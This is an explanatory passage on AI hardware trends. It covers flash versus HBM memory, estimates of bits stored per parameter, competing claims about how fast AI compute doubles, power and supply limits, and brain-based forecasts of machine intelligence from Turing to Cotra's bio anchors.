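Since flash density still doubles about every three years, some engineers want to use flash where DRAM has run short of space. High-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed and SK hynix later helped to develop, stacks flash dies in the same way as HBM. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research roadmap, lists it among the emerging kinds of memory for AI. Ma and Patterson compare rough figures for one stack of each:

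| Property | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | Up to 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Delay before data arrives | Thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Rewriting | Wears out the cells | Practically unlimited |

Flash suits a model's parameters because they do not change while the model is in use and the processor can request them in large blocks. The model adds to its key-value cache with every token, which would wear out flash cells. Ma and Patterson therefore want to keep the cache in HBM and use flash for parameters and large, slowly changing collections of documents.

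Flash would allow larger models but would not make dense ones faster. Reading a full HBM4 stack once takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds for a full flash stack. A dense model that filled its flash could therefore generate only about three tokens a second for one user, regardless of the number of stacks. A sparse model that reads a thirtieth of its parameters per token could generate about 96. High-bandwidth flash therefore suits sparse models much better, at least with small batches.

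Other proposals would increase bandwidth. Ma and Patterson favour placing processing circuits on separate dies right next to the memory, which they expect to give two to five times the usual bandwidth for the same power. Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack has less surface area for cooling. Qualcomm has prioritised capacity instead. Its AI200 card has 768 gigabytes of the cheaper DRAM used in phones, nearly ten times as much memory as an H100, but this DRAM has lower bandwidth than HBM.

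### What memory capacity buys

A processor with more memory can hold a larger model, handle longer conversations or serve more users, but memory used for one of these is unavailable for the others. Rubin's 288 gigabytes could hold 288 billion parameters at one byte each or 576 billion at four bits each, with no room left for caches. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs at least three such processors.

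Researchers have also tried to measure how much information each parameter can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-type models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704 bits. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

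A model's predictions can be used to compress data, because a likely token needs a shorter code than an unlikely one. The number of bits memorised is then

bits in the dataset − bits needed to encode it with the trained model's help.

As the datasets got larger, this number rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Models trained at 16-bit precision stored an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter, and the headline estimate is 3.6. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. These are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters.

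If the estimate holds for larger models, 100 billion parameters can store 360 billion bits, or 45 gigabytes. That is less than a quarter of the 200 gigabytes they occupy at 16 bits each, which fits the finding that models still work when compressed to four bits per parameter. A model that stored 3.6 bits in every parameter could not be compressed to three bits per parameter without losing some of that information. However, 100 billion parameters is 5,000 times as many as the largest model in the random-data experiment had, so this is a long extrapolation.

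Experiments with facts give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit with 100 repetitions. The paper's own tests suggest a higher capacity, because the width a model needed to memorise a dataset perfectly grew only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. That trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the model would eventually have to store more bits than its parameters contain.

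*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites a study which found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. By that study's estimate, a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, with 100 passes through the data. At one byte each, those parameters would fill the memory of three and a half Rubin processors.

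Doubling memory can roughly double the number of facts a model holds, provided training repeats them often enough, but skill does not follow the same rule. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary text and found that models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, the models memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen, presumably because patterns shared by many passages take less room than the passages themselves. Commercial models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 500 tokens.

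## Claims that AI computing doubles every few months

People who cite exponential growth in AI computing usually mean the computation used to train a model or the combined power of all AI processors sold, and rarely the power of a single chip. They quote doubling times of three to nine months. That is much faster than any version of Moore's law, mainly because companies spend more on computing every year.

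### Training runs: from 3.4 months to 5.2

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that computation in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Its unit of computation, the petaflop/s-day, is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

The full analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, selected well-known results that had used a lot of computation for their time. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of processors by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 that begins the series, the second method gives

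2 processors × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 33% ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days.

Counting the operations in 90 passes through 1.2 million images gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error at one end of the series would change the doubling time by only about a tenth.

The choice of end point matters more. OpenAI's series ends with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of late 2017, which used an exceptional number of processors, and ending on an outlier makes the trend line too steep. Some of the researchers who later founded Epoch AI repeated the analysis with models up to mid-2021 and found a doubling time of about six months from 2012 onwards. That is roughly 18 doublings in nine and a half years, no more than OpenAI had already counted by late 2017. Growth in the computation used by the largest models had also paused.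 GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6 times a year means doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Companies seldom publish these numbers, so many recent data points are outsiders' estimates and could be far from the true values.

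Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about 3,400 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, equivalent to doubling roughly every eight months between the two. If the 3.4-month trend had continued, Grok 4 would have used about 50,000 times as much computation as it did. The 3.4-month figure describes growth from 2012 to 2017, not the current rate.

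### All the AI chips sold

A training run can grow quickly because a company moves more of its chips to it, so the growth of training runs is a poor measure of how much computing exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total from company accounts, analysts' figures and media reports. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of NVIDIA's H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation processors, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most of the estimates, the 90% range runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to about 1.5 times it. The estimates count all delivered chips, including some that are not yet running and any that have since been retired.

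Early in 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. In October, it revised that rate by splitting the period. Sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand for chatbots rose sharply, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. The earlier rate averaged a surge and a slower period, so it was a poor guide to later growth. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and NVIDIA had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips.

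Both rates describe *new* computing, although Epoch AI presented the earlier one as growth in total capacity. Total capacity is the sum of all past sales, so it follows their growth with a delay. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The capacity of the largest single data centre has grown faster than sales. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the current largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

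### Google's target and NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

Google's figure is a target for serving capacity, the ability to answer users' requests, and does not cover training runs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity*, reports that Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that this capacity had to double every six months and grow 1,000-fold within four or five years. Doubling every six months gives 1,024-fold growth in five years but only 256-fold in four.

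The target also includes gains from software. Vahdat repeated the six-month figure in a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, this time for the number of tokens Google can generate. 张, in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, reports Vahdat's view that software probably contributes at least as much as hardware. If the two contribute equally, hardware only has to double once a year. The target is plausible when both are counted, since, as noted earlier, Li found that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the fourfold yearly growth Google is aiming for.

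NVIDIA's claims are about individual chips. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, said in a 2023 conference talk that the speed at which one of its processors runs AI models had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years, a doubling every year. He split the gain into

1,000 = 16 (numbers with fewer bits) × 12.5 (more powerful instructions) × 2.5 (smaller transistors) × 2 (skipping zeros).

Multiplication circuits grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 fits about 16 times as many in the same area. Smaller transistors, the part closest to Moore's law, contributed less than anything else except skipping zeros. Without the gains from using fewer bits and skipping zeros, the remaining improvement is a factor of 31, or a doubling every two years.

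NVIDIA advertised that a rack of its Blackwell processors runs a very large language model up to 30 times as fast as the same number of H100s. That test used 4-bit numbers for the new chips and required quick responses, which favours a rack with fast internal links. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

The five rates lead to very different totals if they continue for five years:

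| Claim | What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2017 | Computation in the largest training runs | 3.4 months | About 200,000 times |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | Computation in leading language models' training | 5.2 months | 3,100 times |
| Google, target | Capacity to serve users, including software gains | 6 months | 1,024 times |
| Epoch AI, since 2024 | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 98 times |
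| NVIDIA, 2012–2022 | Speed of one chip running AI models | 12 months | 32 times |

### Multiplying the growth factors

The claims are compatible because each covers a different part of the same product:

total computing = number of chips × speed per chip × time in use.

If the three quantities grow in a year by factors a, b and c, the total grows by a × b × c, so moderate growth in each produces much faster growth in the total. If each doubles in a year, the total grows eightfold, which is a doubling every four months. As with Moore's 1975 breakdown, each quantity's share of the growth has to be measured in doublings, because doublings add up.

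Time in use should include only productive time, which is why Vahdat dismisses FLOPS as a vanity metric. In a cluster of 100,000 processors, something is always broken, and one failure can send the whole job back to its last saved state, so the chips have to repeat work.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough breakdown of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Training runs have become longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) puts the growth in speed per chip at about 1.6 times a year since 2015. The number of chips must therefore have grown by about 5 / (1.4 × 1.6) = 2.2 times a year. Over the past decade the usual number format shrank from 32 bits to 8 or fewer, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Two halvings in ten years account for a factor of about 1.15 a year in chip speed, which leaves 1.39 for other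 improvements to the chip.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.23 | 1.16 | 50% |
| Longer runs | 1.40 | 0.49 | 21% |
| Better chips at the same precision | 1.39 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Fewer bits per number | 1.15 | 0.20 | 9% |
| All four multiplied | 5.0 | 2.32 | 100% |

The periods do not match exactly, and the calculation assumes that the figure of 1.6 includes the gain from fewer bits. NVIDIA's split would assign more to fewer bits and less to better chips. The share for longer runs is lower than Epoch AI's estimate of a third, but that estimate starts in 2018. If longer runs did supply a third of the growth, using more chips would supply only about 37%. If the figure of 1.6 leaves out the gain from fewer bits, using more chips would supply about 41%. In either case, using more chips remains the largest single source of growth.

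Two of the four sources of growth are nearly exhausted. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision have been made, with little or no room below 4 bits. It also calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Without those two factors, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.1, and the doubling time would lengthen to a little over seven months. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

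### Better chips, or bigger ones?

How much of the growth counts as technical progress depends on whether computing power is measured per chip, per dollar or per watt. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates list the number, price and rated power of each type of chip sold. By these estimates, computing power grew 2.96-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, excluding Amazon's oldest AI chips, for which there is no price.

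| Measure of quantity | Third quarter 2024 | Third quarter 2025 | Growth in quantity | Growth in computing per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.0 million | 2.7 million | 1.35 | 2.20 |
| Dollars | 28.9 billion | 51.2 billion | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| Watts | 1.06 billion | 2.12 billion | 1.99 | 1.49 |

Most of the growth seems to come from better technology when computing is counted in chips, but most of it comes from using more electricity when it is counted in watts. The results differ because NVIDIA's Blackwell processors have a second die, which adds to their cost and power draw. Speed per chip therefore rose partly because each chip contains more silicon. Buyers pay for both chips and electricity, so the lower two rows are the better guide to progress. That year was also unusually good because Blackwell replaced the previous generation.

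The longer trends differ in the same way. A watt is a joule per second, so operations per second per watt equals operations per joule.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per AI chip | Since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| AI computing per dollar spent | Since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| AI computing per dollar, across chip generations | Since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
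| AI computing per joule | Leading chips | About 30% | 2.7 years |
| Computing per joule, all computers | 1946–2009 | 56% | 1.6 years |

Epoch AI's 49% estimate of progress per dollar tracks what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter, after inflation. That amount hardly rose until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over, so the fitted rate depends on where in the chip cycle the series ends. Epoch AI's 32% estimate compares generations of chips over more than a decade and is safer to extrapolate.

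Lower numerical precision can inflate such figures. The same overview compares NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 with its H100 of 2022, which cost six times as much but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. That implies that computation per dollar doubled every year and a half and that the H100 is about 100 times as fast. By NVIDIA's published specifications, it is only about 47 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The ratio is close to 100 only if the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the P100 uses 16-bit ones, so about half of the 17-fold gain comes from using fewer bits.

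The last row of the table is Koomey's law. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, and his colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the first electronic computers. He later found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to a little over two and a half years. The end of Dennard scaling was the main cause of this slowdown, which lowers the gain over a decade from more than 80-fold to about 14-fold.

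This slowdown also applies to AI chips. Epoch AI says their energy efficiency improves by 40% a year and also that it doubles every 2.7 years, but at 40% a year it would double in 2.1 years. Epoch AI's example supports the slower rate, since the B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), an improvement of 32% a year. Specialised processors are far more efficient than ordinary ones, but their efficiency improves at about the rate that Koomey found for computers in general after 2000.

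### What remains if spending stops growing

The identity can also be written in money:

total computing = spending × computing per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold gain in computing per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. Rising spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings.

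Spending adds to growth in computation only while budgets keep rising, so a company that spends the same amount every year gets growth only from better chips. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. If current growth rates continued, a run five years later would use about 3,100 times as much computation and cost $525 billion. With the budget fixed at $1 billion, the later run would use about 7 times as much computation as the first. The doubling time would lengthen from five months to 1.7 years, or to 2.5 years if chips improved at their longer-run rate.

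In 2018, OpenAI similarly attributed its trend primarily to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit that growth eventually, but the hardware for the largest runs then cost only a few million dollars, so spending could still grow a lot.

Computing per dollar keeps growing when spending levels off, but it might grow more slowly. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, and if Wright's law holds for AI processors, their costs fall as cumulative production grows. A long period of flat sales could then slow both the research and the fall in costs.

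### How long money, power and chips can keep up

Epoch AI thinks the trends in training are likely to continue through 2030, but its estimates for the wider industry suggest that this would require a steep rise in spending. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending has to grow 1.68-fold a year. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. At that growth rate, it would pass $13 trillion a year in five years, more than a tenth of the world economy.

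Spending has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which works out at a little over 50% a year. Alphabet alone plans to spend $195 to $205 billion in 2026, according to Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (2026). But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. They can do this for years, but not indefinitely, if investors expect the revenue to follow.

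The leading AI developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a company's computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share rises by 60% a year, so a company with a tenth of the total would own all of it in about five years. Its growth would have to fall to the industry's rate long before then.

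Electricity is the limit Vahdat worries about most. He told Sequoia Capital that Google seems to know how to solve its other problems in time, but that power remains a long-term constraint. If Google needs a gigawatt in a given year and the utility can supply only 700 megawatts, Google may have to build solar panels and batteries for the rest.

The arithmetic supports him. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, power use grows 1.9-fold. Epoch AI puts the capacity of AI data centres at roughly tens of gigawatts in late 2025. Starting from 20 gigawatts, capacity would exceed 500 after five years at that rate, about as much power as the United States uses on average. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, so a lack of power need not stop growth in the next year or two. But doubling every nine months until 2030 would require new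 power stations and transmission lines on a scale that the electricity industry has not shown it can deliver.

Chip production has its own bottlenecks, and the shortage described earlier suggests that memory may already be the tightest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic production. These companies can get more processor dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they already use nearly all the HBM and packaging. Supply of those two can grow only as fast as their makers add production lines.

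AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, expected the world's AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. Sales have so far grown somewhat faster than that despite the shortages, which shows that such limits are easy to overestimate in the short run.

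## Forecasting machine intelligence from hardware

A growth rate for hardware becomes a forecast of machine intelligence once someone decides how much hardware intelligence needs. The usual yardstick is the human brain, and the argument then has three premises:

1. We can estimate how much information the brain stores and how fast it works.
2. Computers will reach that level at a date that follows from their doubling time.
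3. Machines with comparable abilities will follow soon afterwards.

The second premise is a short calculation. If today's computers have capacity H, the brain has capacity B and computers double every T years, the wait is

T × log₂(B / H) years.

Computer capacity would have to double about ten times to match a brain with a thousand times the capacity of today's computers, which would take 15 years if capacity doubles every 18 months.

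### A billion binary digits by the year 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Computers were then only a few years old. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

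Turing based the figure of 10^9 on estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He preferred the low end, and thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of the storage while visual memories took up most of the rest. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9.

Turing did not assume a doubling time, but his forecast implies one of four years. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, stored 174,380 bits, and reaching 10^9 bits in fifty years would take 12.5 doublings. That rate was cautious by later standards. He thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

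He expected the main difficulty to be programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could produce

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9

digits in fifty years, just enough to fill the machine's store if they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then teaching it.

### Memory in 2000, conversation in 2025

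Home computers reached Turing's figure of 10^9 bits on schedule. In about 2000, new ones typically had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory, and 128 megabytes is slightly more than 10^9 bits. They reached it even earlier if magnetic storage is included, as it was in Turing's own count. About 94% of the Manchester computer's storage was on magnetic tracks, the forerunner of the hard disk, and home computers had 125-megabyte disks by the early 1990s. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Moravec (1998), puts the memory of 1990 supercomputers at a billion bytes, eight times Turing's figure.

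By 2000, growth in computer memory had not produced machines that could hold a real conversation. ALICE, one of the best-known chat programs of that year, compared each typed sentence with patterns that people had written in advance and returned a matching reply. ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist, had worked in much the same way. After more than three decades of growth in memory, chat programs had longer lists of replies but no better way of producing them.

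Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's original three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. The researchers gave some of the language models only minimal instructions and told others to also play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short messages and leaves out full stops.

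| System | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the human | Games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 125 |

Interrogators in both groups of participants chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person. Online workers chose Llama 65% of the time and students 45%, but neither group could reliably tell it from a person. Turing set a lower standard, which a machine meets by fooling 30% of interrogators. He correctly forecast how much memory ordinary computers would have, but by this test his forecast of when they would meet that standard was about 25 years too early.

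The result is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing might have hoped. ELIZA fell only seven percentage points short of his standard and did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Jones and Bergen therefore describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona also doubled its success rate with no change in hardware.

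Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At eight bits each, they occupy 405 gigabytes, or 3.2 × 10^12 bits, which is about 3,200 times Turing's estimate. At 16 bits each, the factor is about 6,500. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5. Llama's memory was enough to pass, but the minimum could be much lower, since smaller models might also pass.

Turing was much further off about speed. Llama needs about two operations per parameter, or 810 billion operations, to produce each token. According to Moravec, the first electronic computers did a few thousand calculations a second. At 3,000 a second, one token would take almost nine years. Producing ten tokens a second takes about 8 trillion operations a second, nearly three billion times the speed of those early computers.

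### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec tried to match the brain's processing as well as its memory. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

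1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that the retina's processing equals 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The result of the last step depends on which measure is used to scale from the retina to the brain. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by the number of neurons would give 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate. He supported the higher figure by pointing to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with chess hardware equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.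 But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have led to a different estimate from the same match.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory by assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. This gives 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. He observed that computers had kept roughly the same ratio throughout their history.

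According to Moravec, the capacity of computers doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. AI researchers typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so his prediction required 17.6 more doublings, which could take about 22 months each and still meet the deadline.

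Processing power arrived roughly when Moravec predicted. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a home-computer graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000, performs around 10^14 operations a second at 32-bit precision, according to the company's specifications. But it has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of the 100,000 gigabytes Moravec thought a brain needs. That much memory would have cost about $156,000 at the low prices of April 2025, and at least $2 million at the prices of September 2026. He expected the machine's whole "brain" to cost about $1,000. If memory prices returned to their 2025 level and then halved every 4.3 years, their average rate after 2010, the memory alone would reach $1,000 in the 2050s.

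The ratio of memory to speed that Moravec considered stable no longer holds. NVIDIA's B200 has about 1/12,000 of a byte of memory for each operation per second. This would be a serious problem for his forecast if a machine needed as much memory as the brain. But Llama did about as well as human players with about 1/250 of the memory he estimated for the brain, which suggests that convincing conversation, at least, needs far less.

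### Counting synapses

The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's estimate as a lower limit and calculated an upper limit from the brain's individual signals. He assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses that carry 100 signals a second, at five bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second.

Bostrom rounds this to 10^17, but his dates fit the unrounded number. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming that speed doubles every 12 or 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024.

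Bostrom was right about both hardware forecasts. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, as he noted in a postscript, and the fastest supercomputers passed 10^17 around 2018 and 2.5 × 10^17 in 2020. Machine ability advanced more slowly, and in the same postscript he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had outlined a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, by about 2033. In 2008 he added that he gave this a probability of less than 50%.

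He expected machine intelligence to arrive some time after the hardware. He allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines and guessed that neuroscience would need about 15 years to work out the brain's basic learning methods. He assumed memory would not be a constraint because computers had always had about one byte for each operation per second, but this assumption, like Moravec's, turned out to be wrong.

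Kurzweil, who disagreed with Tuomi about whether such curves were real, forecast when $1,000 would buy as much computing capacity as a human brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) estimates that capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. Kurzweil assumed that computing per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time would keep getting shorter, so $1,000 would buy one brain's worth in about 2023 and the whole human race's worth in about 2049. From 2000 onwards he also counted only simple neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He reckoned that this brought the dates forward by about six years.

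Hardware fell short of this curve, although Kurzweil described progress as exactly on track in a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book. He gave the latest point on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second. If that is the amount per dollar, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, about 150 times less than he had forecast for 2023. He also said that human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, which he expected in 2029. Even if that too is per dollar, $1,000 would then buy 10^15, a twentieth of his 2001 estimate of the brain's capacity.

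He forecast machine ability more accurately than hardware. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version four years early. He has a bet on a much harder version, with two-hour interviews. If this ability had required brain-level hardware at $1,000, it should have been late too.

Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity", a rupture in human history caused by machine intelligence, depends even less on the brain estimate. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument, he chose 2045 because he expected the world by the mid-2040s to produce a billion times as much computing power each year as all living human brains have. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion. In his own scenario, yearly production already matches the computing power of all human brains in the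 early 2030s.

### The cost of training

All these forecasts are based on how much hardware it takes to *run* a mind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much it takes to *train* one. She tried to predict when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

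Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 operations per second, and she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many because human designs are less efficient. Such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. For training, Cotra used

training operations = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience and P the number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how the amount of training data grows with the size of the model. H is the "horizon", roughly the length of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word this may be a second, but for running a company it may be years.

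Cotra's median estimates range from 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones. Most of this ten-millionfold range comes from H, since a year has about 30 million seconds. She also considered "anchors" such as all the computation that evolution performed and the computation of one human childhood. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs only about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, several hundred times as many. One can therefore start from the same estimate of the brain's speed and conclude either that developers passed the required level years ago or that they are still eleven orders of magnitude below it.

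To estimate when transformative AI might arrive, Cotra combined forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress, which lowers the computation needed for a given result. *Biological Anchors*, a review of her work, gives her probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median was 2090 under conservative assumptions and 2040 under aggressive ones, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

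In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander compares Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. She expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, doubling every six and a half months, but it grew 10.7-fold a year, doubling every three and a half months. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. Putting the newer numbers into an updated version of her model moves its forecast date to about 2030.

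A rough calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10^23 operations. If effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the lowest estimated requirement, 10^31, in 2034 and the highest, 10^38, in 2047. At 10.7-fold a year, it would reach them in 2028 and 2035. The faster rate reaches the highest requirement at about the same time as the slower rate reaches the lowest, so it makes up for a ten-millionfold error in the brain-based estimate. Neither rate can last that long if budgets and power supplies stop growing so fast, which is one reason Cotra's model gave later dates.

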